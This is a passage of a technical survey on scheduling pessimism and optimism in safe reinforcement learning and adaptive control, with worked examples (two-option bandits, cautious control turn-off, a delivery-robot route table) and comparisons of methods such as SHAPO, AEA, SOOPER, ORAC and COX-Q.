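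*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) compares two schedules for pessimism and counts the harm during training. Before each update, its algorithm looks for a slightly different policy that should perform worse, rather than subtracting uncertainty from reward. It calculates which change would improve that worse policy and applies the change to the actual one. A number δ limits how far the two policies may differ. Under a simple model of the agent's uncertainty, the worse policy is the most likely one at a given low percentile of plausible performance, so a larger δ means more pessimism.

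The uncertainty cost gives more weight to rare actions that turn out badly. Mani and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the policy picks actions from a normal distribution. With the limit in their example, a bad action three standard deviations from the average changes the policy about 30% more than it would in ordinary training, and an equally rare good action changes it about 24% less. Actions within one standard deviation have nearly the same effect as in ordinary training.

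One schedule keeps δ fixed. The agent's uncertainty shrinks as it collects data, so an adjustment of constant size corresponds to an ever more extreme percentile and the agent becomes more pessimistic over time. The other schedule keeps the percentile fixed, and δ shrinks. The table applies their formula to both, with 0.0001 as the fixed δ, the value that most often worked best.

| Steps of experience | Percentile if δ stays at 0.0001 | δ if the percentile stays at 5% |
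|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 0.0135 |
| 5,000 | 16% | 0.00027 |
| 20,000 | 2.3% | 0.000068 |
| 10 million | Almost 0% | 0.00000014 |

Mani and colleagues prefer a fixed δ. They argue that low pessimism early on lets the agent explore, while higher pessimism later guards against the remaining uncertainty. They also point out that successive steps are similar, so 10 million of them contain far less information than 10 million independent samples. A δ that shrinks with the number of steps can therefore remove the pessimism too soon. For the same reason, the percentiles in the table do not realistically describe how pessimistic the agent is.

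They added the method to several existing algorithms and trained each version with five random seeds. In two navigation tasks, they measured the safety cost per step over 10 million steps. In two walking tasks, they counted every fall over 5 million steps. The method improved safety, task performance or both in every task. It also made episodes with very high costs rarer.

The experiments support some pessimism during learning, but they don't show that it should rise over time. Both schedules did better than the original algorithm, and fixed percentiles of 1% and 40% both gave good results on one navigation task. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Mani and colleagues searched for good values of δ on these tasks but kept the original algorithms' settings fixed.

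This rising schedule is much milder than the one Lütjens and colleagues used. It starts close to neutral and never rewards uncertainty, so it gives the agent no incentive to seek out situations it is uncertain about.

Other recent studies vary the amount of caution between runs but keep it constant within each run. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), more pessimism made an agent keep to its safety limit more reliably during learning but lowered its performance. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) compared cautious, neutral and optimistic settings of a controller over repeated rounds of training. The control error never rose from one accepted round to the next with the cautious setting, but it fluctuated with the other two, generally most with the optimistic one. However, only the cautious version had a screening step that could reject a round, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of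 caution. A smaller control error also does not necessarily mean fewer failures.

### Scheduling the penalty for failure

A penalty for known failures, such as falls, can hold back an untrained agent much as a penalty for uncertainty can. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. It earns reward for moving forwards and loses it for falling. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it makes progress, so it first learns that moving is bad and may settle on standing still.

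MacGlashan and colleagues diagnosed this by having the agent learn a separate value for each part of the reward and measuring how much each part influenced its actions. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for progress, and the order reversed as the robot improved. Since the agent's total value is a weighted sum of the separate values, designers can change the weight of one part without the agent having to relearn its predictions.

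The weight on falling rose from 0.01 to 1 over the course of training. In ten trials, the robot made more forward progress early in training than it did with a constant weight of 1. The agent eventually found good policies with the constant weight too, so the benefit of the schedule was faster learning. However, a robot that tries to walk before it knows how is likely to fall more often. That is a reasonable trade in a simulator, but it may not be on a machine that breaks when it falls.

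A robot can sometimes learn safely with the full penalty in place from the start. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk over 500 episodes, with more than ten repetitions. With only the main reward, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 0.85 probability of breaking its limits. A fixed penalty kept it within the limits throughout learning. The paper also proposes ROGER, a method that adjusts the weights of the reward and the penalties as the robot learns, but not according to epistemic uncertainty.

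An agent early in training can also rely on a working policy that someone has already trained or written. In the main part of their study, Tai and colleagues gave the agent access to such a policy, which they call an oracle although it need not be very good. The agent estimates the value of its own action and of the oracle's, and adds its uncertainty to each estimate. If the oracle's total is higher by a large enough margin, the agent takes the oracle's action and learns to imitate it. This uses uncertainty optimistically, but it directs exploration towards the oracle's actions.

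On a simulated four-legged walker, an ordinary agent first learned to stand still and needed about 300,000 more steps to discover a stable walk. With an oracle that could mostly walk, the agent learned in about 15% of the steps the ordinary agent needed. The agent learned slightly more slowly than it would have alone when the oracle was stuck in a poor policy, because it kept returning to the oracle's actions whenever it was uncertain.

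## When caution prevents the learning that would end it

An uncertainty penalty can keep an agent uncertain, because the agent learns nothing more about an option that the penalty makes it avoid. This may be why Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor never reached its target speed with the largest penalty weights.

### Two options

Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B at every step. It has tried A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and B once, with a reward of 0.8. Both figures happen to equal the true averages. The agent picks the option with the higher score, where

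score = mean − c/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and c is the penalty weight. If c is 0.5, A scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and B scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30, so the agent chooses A. Each further trial of A slightly shrinks A's penalty and leaves B's score at 0.30. The agent therefore never tries B again and loses 0.3 of reward at every step.

The agent chooses B only if 0.8 − c is greater than 0.5 − c/10, that is, only if c is below 1/3. If c is just below 1/3, the agent tries B, B's penalty shrinks, and the agent settles on B, the better option. A slightly higher c keeps it on A forever. When c is 0.5, two more trials of B would be enough to make the agent switch if B's average stayed at 0.8, because B's score would rise to 0.51 and A's score can never exceed 0.5. The agent will not make those trials itself, but a mentor could supply them.

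An agent without a penalty gets stuck only if its single trial of B gives a reward below 0.5. With c at 0.5, the cautious agent chooses B next only if the trial gives more than 0.95. If B's rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent without a penalty rejects B 7% of the time, and the cautious agent rejects it 77% of the time.

An optimistic rule adds c/√n instead of subtracting it. A then scores 0.55 and B scores 1.30, so the agent tries B and keeps choosing it. This rule can also be wrong. If B's true average were 0.2 and the first trial had been lucky, the agent would typically try B four more times before B's score fell below A's, losing 1.2 in total. The cautious agent loses more than this after five steps, and its loss keeps growing because it never discovers its mistake.

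(A fixed bonus can still abandon a good option after a very bad first trial. Standard optimistic rules therefore let the bonus grow slowly with the total number of steps, so that every option eventually gets another chance.)

### A controller that turns itself off

Control engineers ran into this problem decades ago in adaptive control, where a controller runs a machine while estimating how the machine responds. In a simple case, the machine's output is b × u plus noise, where u is the controller's input and b is the gain. The controller wants the output to equal a target w, but it knows the gain only as an estimate b̂ with variance p. Apart from the noise, its expected squared error is

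(b̂u − w)² + pu²

The second term is an uncertainty penalty that nobody had to add. It appears because a wrong estimate of the gain causes a larger error when the input is larger. The input that minimises the sum is

u = b̂w/(b̂² + p)

Engineers call this cautious control. If b̂ and w are both 1, the input is 1 when p is 0, 0.5 when p is 1, and 0.1 when p is 9. A controller that ignored its uncertainty would use an input of 1 in all three cases and might badly overshoot the target.

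A small input reveals little about the gain, because most of the output is noise. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) gives the variance of the gain after one more observation as pQ/(u²p + Q), where Q is the variance of the noise. The table uses this formula with b̂, w and Q set to 1.

| Variance p | Cautious input | Share of p removed by the cautious input | Share of p removed by an input of 1 |
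|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 8% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 8% | 90% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

The controller therefore takes its least informative actions when p, the variance of its gain estimate, is largest. If the gain is constant, p can't rise, so caution usually only slows the learning. But the gain of a real machine may drift as parts wear or conditions change, and each step of drift adds to p. The formulas imply that one cautious step removes at most (b̂w)²/Q from p, however large p is. If drift adds more than that at every step while the gain estimate stays about the same, p keeps growing and the input keeps shrinking until the controller does almost nothing. This is called the turn-off phenomenon, and it is the subject of the report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971).

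In the example, drift would have to add at least 1 to the variance at each step, which is very fast. With an estimated gain of 0.1, adding 0.01 per step would be enough. This fits the observation in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025) that turn-off usually happens when the gain or the control signal is small. Ritschel considers cautious control useful for machines whose properties are constant or nearly constant, but unsuitable for those that change over time. If the estimated gain reaches exactly zero, so does the input, and the controller learns nothing more about the gain.

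### Choosing actions for what they reveal

Cautious control minimises the error at the next step only. Around 1960, Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which the controller also accounts for how each input will improve its later decisions. Each input both steers the machine and provides information about it. On the last step there are no later decisions to improve, so the cautious input is the best one. With more steps left, it can be worth using what engineers call a probe, an input that causes a larger error now but gives a better estimate of the gain.

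The two options can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the agent knows that A gives 0.5, and that B gives either 0.8, with probability q, or 0.2. One trial will reveal which. If B is good, the agent gains 0.3 on each of its h remaining steps, and if B is bad, it loses 0.3 once. Trying B pays if

q × h > 1 − q

or, equivalently, if q is greater than 1/(h + 1). With one step left, B must be more likely good than bad. With ten steps left, a probability of just over 9% is enough, and with a thousand, about 0.1%.

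Exact solutions like this are rare because the controller has to plan for what it may learn as well as what the machine may do. For a machine with one unknown gain, Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, uses three numbers: the current output, the estimated gain and the standard deviation of that estimate. With ten unknown quantities, the estimates alone take 10 means and 55 variances and covariances. Each input can lead to many sets of estimates, and each set has its own best next input. Klenske and Hennig show that the expected cost has no closed formula even with one unknown gain and two steps. *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control* (Dey and Moore, 1997) reports that exact solutions exist for only a handful of very simple systems, and that some of those are numerical.

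Åström describes one such numerical solution, for a machine whose output accumulates its inputs. When the estimates were poor and the output was moderately far from its target, the optimal controller acted more strongly than the cautious one. When the output was very far off, the two acted almost identically, presumably because a large correction is informative anyway. In a simulation, the gain varied tenfold and changed sign partway through. The dual controller alternated between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero, and controlled the machine with little difficulty.

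Many practical methods start from a cautious controller and add some probing, as Wittenmark (2002) explains in *Adaptive dual control*. A simple version sets a minimum size for the input. Suppose the minimum is 0.5, the gain doesn't drift, and the estimate stays at 1. Four steps at the minimum then reduce the variance from 9 to 0.9. The cautious input is now 0.53, so the controller no longer needs the minimum. Ritschel points out that the minimum doesn't prevent turn-off but adds a disturbance when turn-off occurs.

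Another method puts the value of learning into the cost. For the simple machine here, a formula that Ritschel gives becomes

u = b̂w/(b̂² − ρp)

Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious controller, setting it to 0 gives one that ignores uncertainty, and setting it to a positive value gives one that actively learns. When b̂ and w are both 1 and the variance p is 9, the input is 0.1 for ρ = −1, 1 for ρ = 0, and 1.82 for ρ = 0.05. When ρ is positive, the input needs a limit because it grows without bound as ρp approaches b̂².

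### The lower of two value estimates

Deep reinforcement learning often includes a similar penalty for a reason unrelated to safety. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a learned measuring instrument. The actor shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highest, and these tend to include actions that it rates too highly. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, its highest estimate will be about 1.54 on average. The critic also learns the values of earlier states from its own estimates of later ones, so the error spreads.

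TD3 and SAC, two widely used algorithms from 2018, counter this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. The lower of two numbers equals their mean minus half their difference, so this amounts to an uncertainty penalty based on ensemble disagreement, with a fixed weight of one half. The penalty reduces the inflation in the values, but it also affects which actions the agent tries.

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) calls this side effect pessimistic underexploration. An actor that maximises the lower estimate concentrates on a narrow range of actions near that estimate's peak, even if the peak is in the wrong place. SAC partly compensates by rewarding random behaviour, but its random actions fall equally on both sides of the actor's current preference, even if the agent has already explored one of them. Optimistic Actor-Critic instead shifts exploration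 towards actions with a high upper estimate.

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found evidence that the lower estimate can harm data collection. They shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its normal size on simulated control tasks, and its performance fell. To test whether this was only because a small network can't represent a good policy, they also trained a full-size actor on the data the small actors had collected. The full-size actor did worse when the data came from smaller actors, so the data were part of the problem. The small actors' critics gave lower values than the full-size actors' critics, and the small actors chose from a narrower range of actions.

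When Mastikhina and colleagues replaced the lower of the two estimates with their mean or the higher one, the small actors often improved considerably. On one task, making a one-legged robot hop, a small actor did better than the full-size actor that used the lower estimate. The effect was weaker when the agents learned from images. These results come from simulated tasks, where trying a bad action damages nothing.

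### Letting the agent adjust its pessimism

Like any worst-case rule, taking the lowest estimate becomes more pessimistic as designers add critics. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with ten critics that updated their networks 20 times for every step they took. One version always used the lowest estimate. REDQ, an established method, trains its critics towards the lower of two randomly chosen estimates and its actor on the mean of all ten. AEA, the paper's new method, adjusts the pessimism during training. The table gives final scores on five of the 14 tasks, averaged over ten runs.

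| Task | Lowest of ten | REDQ | AEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 4,828 | 4,744 |
| Humanoid | 5,341 | 5,404 | 5,376 |
| Hopper-stand | 0 | 109 | 935 |
| Humanoid-walk | 2 | 454 | 484 |
| Quadruped-walk | 112 | 932 | 947 |

Always using the lowest estimate prevented almost all learning on some tasks but made little difference on Humanoid. Poor exploration is a plausible cause, but values that are far too low can also spoil what an agent learns from data it already has. AEA had the highest average score on 10 of the 14 tasks, although its lead over REDQ was often smaller than the variation between runs. With two critics and one update per step, it performed about as well as existing methods.

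AEA calculates each value as the ensemble's mean plus κ times its disagreement, so a negative κ makes the estimate pessimistic and a positive κ makes it optimistic. It uses one κ for the critics and another for the actor. Each is adjusted up or down by a small fixed amount, depending on whether the actor's value estimates are mostly above or below the targets that the critics learn from. The critics' κ became negative, while the actor's usually stayed near zero or became positive. The best combination therefore seems to pair cautious value estimates with an actor that does not avoid uncertainty. The κ values differed considerably between tasks, so no single fixed setting would have matched them all.

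Other work has reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) also gives the actor and critic separate levels of pessimism, but designers have to tune them for each task. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) uses two actors to make the agent's behaviour more varied. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the degree of pessimism adaptive and partly random, and notes that some overestimation can help in certain environments. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) bases its pessimism on aleatoric uncertainty instead, and its best penalty weight varied between environments. It suggests that future methods could use epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration.

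Automatic adjustment does not guarantee that the agent will escape the trap. AEA changes κ to reduce errors on the agent's own data, and Werge and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy is limited to situations the agent has visited. In the two-option example, the agent's records would match its estimates perfectly and contain no evidence against B's low score, so a rule that only corrected errors in those records would not reduce c. An actor with a positive κ helps more directly, because it makes the agent try options on which the critics disagree.

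### How long the agent will be in use

Sentenac and colleagues advise pessimism for a short deployment and optimism for a long one, partly because of worst-case results for bandit agents that start with old data. In the worst case, the loss from always choosing the option with the highest lower bound grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the loss from always choosing the option with the highest upper bound grows only with √T once T is large. They proved the first result with a case in which the best option has the least data and the other options always give the same reward. In that case, an agent following the pessimistic rule never chooses the best option unless it does so on the first step.

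Sentenac and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 options. The old data contained 200 trials of each of the first ten options and none of the other ten. The first ten had an average reward of 0.5. In one version, all the untried options had an average reward of 0.25. In the other, one of them had an average of 0.75. The researchers ran every combination 200 times.

| Untried options | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
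|---|---|---|
| All worse than the familiar ones | Pessimism better | Pessimism better |
| One better than all the others | Pessimism better | Optimism better |

The pessimistic agent never tries an unfamiliar option here. In the second version, it loses 0.25 at every step, or about 50 over 200 steps and 500 over 2,000. The optimistic agent has to try many poor options first. Under the formula Sentenac and colleagues used for 200 steps, an option with an average of 0.25 typically needs about 36 trials before its upper bound drops below that of a familiar option. In the first version, ten such options would need about 360 trials, so the optimistic agent would spend all 200 steps on options worse than those it already knew.

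If the old data cover all options equally, the optimistic rule has guarantees at least as good as the pessimistic rule's for any number of steps. Uncertainty is then similar for every option, so a penalty for uncertainty doesn't steer the agent away from a neglected one.

Sentenac and colleagues' own algorithm switches between the two rules using an exploration budget. At each step, it adds up the reward the agent has almost certainly earned so far and compares the total with a benchmark slightly below what the pessimistic rule could guarantee from the start. The agent makes the optimistic choice if the budget allows and the pessimistic choice otherwise. When the agent knows how many steps it has, the budget includes credit for the remaining ones, so the agent explores early and has the most time to use what it learns. When the agent doesn't know, it assumes a short run and doubles the assumed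 length each time it reaches it. It then explores briefly after each doubling, and earns less reward than it would by exploring once at the beginning.

In a test built from records of online advertisements, each option was a model for choosing which advertisement to show. When a new model was better than the existing one, the pessimistic rule earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds and the optimistic rule earned more over 300,000. When the existing model was the best, the pessimistic rule did better at both lengths. The new algorithm did nearly as well as the better rule in each case. All these results measure only lost reward, not injuries or damage.

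### Telling a trapped agent from a careful one

A trapped agent and a rightly careful one both avoid some options, and either may behave consistently for a long time. The average uncertainty along the agent's path does not distinguish them, because it falls whenever an agent keeps repeating familiar actions. In the two-option example, the penalty on A drops from 0.05 after 100 trials to 0.016 after 1,000, while the penalty on B stays at 0.5. Designers therefore have to measure uncertainty about the options the agent does not take. If that uncertainty has stopped falling for an option the agent could safely try, the agent is probably trapped.

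Overlap between the plausible ranges is another sign that caution may be preventing learning. With c at 0.5, B's plausible range runs from 0.3 to 1.3 and A's from 0.45 to 0.55, so the agent has no evidence that B is worse. If it had tried B often enough to narrow the range to between 0.15 and 0.25, it would be right to avoid B. In control, a tiny input is fine if the output is already on target, but if the input stays tiny while the output stays far from the target, the controller may have turned itself off. Klenske and Hennig note that a controller in this state fails to act even when the error is large.

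For an actor-critic agent, designers can compare the critic's predictions with the rewards the agent collects. Predictions that are consistently too low suggest excessive pessimism, especially if the agent also uses a narrow range of actions, as Mastikhina and colleagues' small actors did. A narrow range alone is weak evidence, because a well-trained agent also repeats what works. The comparison also leaves out the actions the agent avoids.

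A more direct test is to make the agent try the avoided option a few times where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator or at low speed. If the agent then keeps choosing that option and does better, its caution was holding it back. Mastikhina and colleagues did something similar when they trained their smallest actor on data from a full-size one. This generally improved the smallest actor's performance on the tasks where shrinking the actor had reduced performance most.

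If the agent can't test B with little loss, the decision depends on how much it would lose in a bad trial. Suppose again that B gives 0.8 with probability q, but the agent loses D if B turns out to be bad. Trying B is worthwhile only if 0.3 × q × h is greater than (1 − q) × D. With q at 10% and D at 0.3, ten remaining steps are enough. If a bad trial wrecks equipment worth 300, the agent needs more than 9,000 steps to justify the risk. With only 1,000 left, the agent is right to stay with A, even though its uncertainty about B will never fall.

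A longer horizon does not make trying B more worthwhile if a bad trial permanently shuts the agent down. The agent then loses the 0.5 per step that it would have earned from A, so both the possible loss and the possible gain grow with h. Trying B is worthwhile only if q is above 62.5%, however many steps remain.

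## Caution about harm combined with curiosity about reward

The cautious agent in the two-option example avoided B because it was unsure how much reward B would bring, though nothing suggested that B was dangerous. A single uncertainty penalty doesn't distinguish uncertainty about reward from uncertainty about harm. Designers can instead have the agent estimate the two separately, using a second signal that counts harmful events such as collisions. The agent then assumes that an unfamiliar action may bring the most reward and the most harm that are plausible, and tries it only if that much harm would be tolerable.

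### Four routes and three rules

Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes, and its designers have limited the safety cost of a trip to 1. In the table, the number after each ± is the robot's epistemic uncertainty. The single-penalty rule takes reward minus safety cost and subtracts both uncertainties, while the single-bonus rule adds them instead. The split rule discards every route whose safety cost plus uncertainty exceeds 1, and ranks the rest by reward plus uncertainty.

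| Route | Reward | Safety cost | Single penalty | Single bonus | Split rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known corridor | 5 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 4.5 (chosen) | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| New hall | 5 ± 3 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 (chosen) |
| New passage beside a stairwell | 6 ± 3 | 0.5 ± 2 | 0.5 | 10.5 (chosen) | Ruled out |
| Known shortcut through a workshop | 6.5 ± 0.2 | 2 ± 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | Ruled out |

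The penalty keeps the robot in the corridor, where it has little left to learn, while the bonus leads it past the stairwell, where it would learn the most but may fall. With the split rule, the robot explores the hall, because it is equally unsure about the reward of the hall and the passage, but only the passage could cause serious harm.

Separate estimates also prevent a large reward from outweighing harm. If the workshop's reward rose to 9, its score under the single penalty would be 6.7, and the robot would drive through the workshop. Under the split rule, the robot would avoid the workshop however large the reward.

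*Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) uses only the single bonus for uncertainty. Its agent maximises (reward + λ × uncertainty)/(1 + λ), so it pursues only reward when λ is 0 and almost only uncertainty when λ is very large. This makes learning efficient, but the formula has no term for harm.

### A safe set that grows

An agent that follows the split rule needs at least one permitted action to start with. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, begins with a few machine settings that the operators know are safe. It tries only settings in this set, and adds others once its measurements show that they are safe too. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods of this type have worked well on real machines but are hard to scale beyond policies with a few adjustable numbers.

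ActSafe applies the idea to agents that learn a model of their environment. The agent starts with a set of safe policies, obtained from a simulator or from demonstrations. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy leads through the states and actions where its model is most uncertain. The new data also improve the model's predictions for similar policies. A robot that has taken a bend at 1 metre per second can better predict what will happen at 1.1. If a pessimistic estimate of a policy's harm is within the allowed limit, the agent adds that policy to the set. It then looks for the policy in the set that earns the most reward.

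During the first stage, the agent may perform its task very badly, because reward has no influence on what it does.

### Handing over to a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that enlarges the safe set while the agent learns its task. It works as follows:

1. The designers provide a safe policy, which they have trained in a simulator or on recorded data to be conservative. It need not perform well.
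2. The agent trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, and uses their disagreement as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
3. Before each action, the agent estimates the safety cost that would follow if it took the action and then let the safe policy act from there on. It makes this estimate pessimistic by adding λ times the uncertainty at every predicted step.
4. It adds the safety cost already incurred in the current run. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the safe policy chooses.
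5. After the run, it retrains the networks on all its data and uses them to improve its own policy.

For example, suppose the budget is 10, λ is 2 and there is no discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 4 and is considering a fast turn. It expects a further cost of 3, and its uncertainty over the predicted steps adds up to 1.5. The total is 4 + 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 10, so the safe policy takes over. After more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, the total is 8 and the agent can make the turn.

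The agent improves its own policy in simulated runs inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. It receives the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. A simulated run ends wherever the safe policy would take over in reality, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would collect from that point. It therefore learns to avoid handing over control only if it can do better than the safe policy.

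With these early endings, handovers became rarer as training went on. When the researchers removed the early endings, the agent's costs stayed high on two tasks, because nothing in the simulated runs indicated which actions would trigger a handover.

### What the guarantee assumes

The paper proves that the expected safety cost stays within the budget in every episode, with a probability that the designers choose. The guarantee covers averages. A policy with an expected cost of 9 satisfies a budget of 10, even if some of its runs cost 15. The proof rests on five assumptions:

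- The uncertainty estimate is calibrated. For every state and action, including those the agent has never tried, the true outcome lies within a known number of standard deviations of the model's prediction.
- The safe policy keeps to the budget in every environment that the designers consider plausible at the start. The assumption also restricts its expected cost in all other states, since it may have to take over anywhere.
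- The environment's response, the reward and the safety cost all change gradually with the state and action, and the designers know the maximum rate of change.
- The environment's response belongs to a known family of smooth functions, and the designers know a bound on its complexity.
- Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution.

Breaking the last assumption seems to make little difference. In simulation, the agent still stayed within its budget when the researchers added uniformly distributed noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

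Calibration matters most because the handover depends on it. If the agent in the example estimates its uncertainty at 0.5 when 1.5 would be justified, it makes the turn when it should hand over. A Gaussian process can be proven to be calibrated if its kernel suits the environment. The tests used an ensemble of neural networks, which has no such proof, although the researchers found its estimates reliable in practice. Singh's audit of the walking-robot model showed that an ensemble's estimates can be far too small.

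The proof also requires a very large λ. Take a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, four numbers to describe the state, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a model that may be off by two standard deviations. If the kernel's bound is also 1, the paper's formula gives

λ = 99 × (1 + √4) × 2/0.1 = 5,940

An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the estimated cost of a single step, although the true cost of a step is never more than 1. With this weight, the agent would follow the safe policy nearly all the time. A practical weight has to be much smaller, and the proof does not cover weights that small.

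### Violations and returns

The case for SOOPER in practice therefore depends on experiments. The researchers ran each one with five random seeds. In simulation, they compared SOOPER with two standard algorithms for constrained learning and with SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy.

| Test | Source of the safe policy | Average cost above the limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
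| Five simulated tasks | Simulator with different physics | Never | As good as or better than any rival that kept to the limit |
| Simulated navigation | 2 million recorded steps | Never | Better than all rivals |
| Swinging up a pole, from images | Simulator with different physics | Never | Near the best possible |
| Real model race car | Simplified simulator | Never | About twice that of the safe policy |
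| Real model race car | About ten minutes of recorded driving | Never | Clearly better than that of the safe policy |

In the simulated tasks, each cost was usually an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

The race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safety cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, like the cost that Kahn and colleagues used for their drone. However, SOOPER needs only a safe policy and an estimate of the safety cost of handing control to it, not an explicit instruction to slow down.

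The choice of safe policy affects how quickly the agent learns. In one navigation test, the researchers halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. An agent whose backup braked kept to its limit but learned more slowly than one whose backup was a policy trained for the larger goal. That policy kept steering the agent towards the goal after a handover, so it also guided exploration. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, whichever backup they had.

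### Whether to be optimistic about harm

An agent that overestimates an action's safety cost may avoid the action and so never correct the estimate, just as it may when it underestimates the reward. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that an agent should be optimistic about both reward and cost when it explores.

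McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. The long route always costs 4. The agent has to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes below 5, so only the long route is acceptable. WCSAC, an established cautious algorithm, often took neither route. They attribute this to overestimates of the long route's cost.

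Their algorithm, ORAC, trains several networks to predict the cost, and explores using an optimistic estimate, the mean prediction minus β times the spread. If two networks predict 5 and 9 for the long route, the mean is 7 and the spread is 2. With a β of 2, the estimate is 3, which is below the limit, so the agent gives cost less weight and is more likely to try the route. ORAC is optimistic only about uncertainty that the agent could reduce by learning, so the agent still prepares for the guard, who appears by chance.

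With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. ORAC's advantage was much smaller in other tasks. In a button-pressing task with the stricter of two safety settings, ORAC's average reward was 11.2 and WCSAC's was 10.1, but ORAC's safety penalty in the worst quarter of episodes was also higher, at 12.7 to WCSAC's 11.4. Both penalties exceeded the limit of 10, and the differences in reward and penalty were small compared with the variation between runs.

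All these figures describe the finished policies. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. In the delivery example, an agent that was optimistic about both cost and reward would choose the passage beside the stairwell, because the lowest plausible cost of that route is zero.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, object that the cost limit should also apply while the agent collects data. Their algorithm, COX-Q, shifts each action towards higher plausible reward but limits the size of the shift. For example, if the average cost estimate is 8 and the limit is 10, the agent makes only half of a shift that would add 4. If the estimate is already above the limit, the agent may make only shifts that do not raise it. COX-Q uses an optimistic cost estimate to choose the direction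 of the shift, but uses the average estimate to limit its size.

Li and colleagues compared the algorithms in three simulated driving scenarios: overtaking, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. One of the algorithms, CAL, estimates cost conservatively and does not explore optimistically. The table gives totals for all three scenarios, with collisions and departures from the road counted as accidents.

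| Algorithm | Accidents in training | Accidents in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC, adapted by Li and colleagues | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had 57% fewer accidents in training than ORAC and slightly fewer in the tests. Compared with CAL, it had 624 more accidents in training but 115 fewer over 6,000 test drives. At that rate, COX-Q's policy would make up for the extra training accidents after about 33,000 drives. That tradeoff is worthwhile in a simulator, and probably also for a large fleet if the training accidents were harmless. With real cars, the thousands of accidents in training would rule out all three algorithms.

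The comparison uses one training run per algorithm and scenario. The training figures leave out the first 5,120 of 512,000 steps, when the agents knew least. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q cannot control costs effectively while its estimates are unreliable. In their navigation tasks, the agents underestimated cost early on and exceeded their limits in both training and testing. Changing the exploration rule made little difference there, and Li and colleagues concluded that the underestimates were the main obstacle.

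The disagreement depends partly on whether the agent starts with a safe policy. ORAC and COX-Q start without one. If such an agent were strictly pessimistic about harm, it might have no permitted actions and never learn anything. McCarthy and colleagues regard access to a safe policy as a strict assumption, but if designers have one, the agent can be pessimistic about harm and still learn, as SOOPER does. Without one, optimism about harm is defensible in a simulator or where each mistake does little damage, but it is hard to defend where a single mistake may injure someone.

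### Caution in the policy update

The sharpness-aware method of Mani and colleagues adds pessimism but not curiosity. Each update aims to improve a slightly worse version of the current policy. In most of their tests, "worse" is measured by reward minus weighted safety cost, so the agent is pessimistic about both together. With algorithms that update reward and cost separately, the method applies the same pessimism to each.

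With a limit of 0.0001, the effect on each update is much smaller than in the earlier example. A bad action three standard deviations from the average gains about 4% in influence, and an equally rare good action loses about 4%, so any benefit has to build up over many updates.

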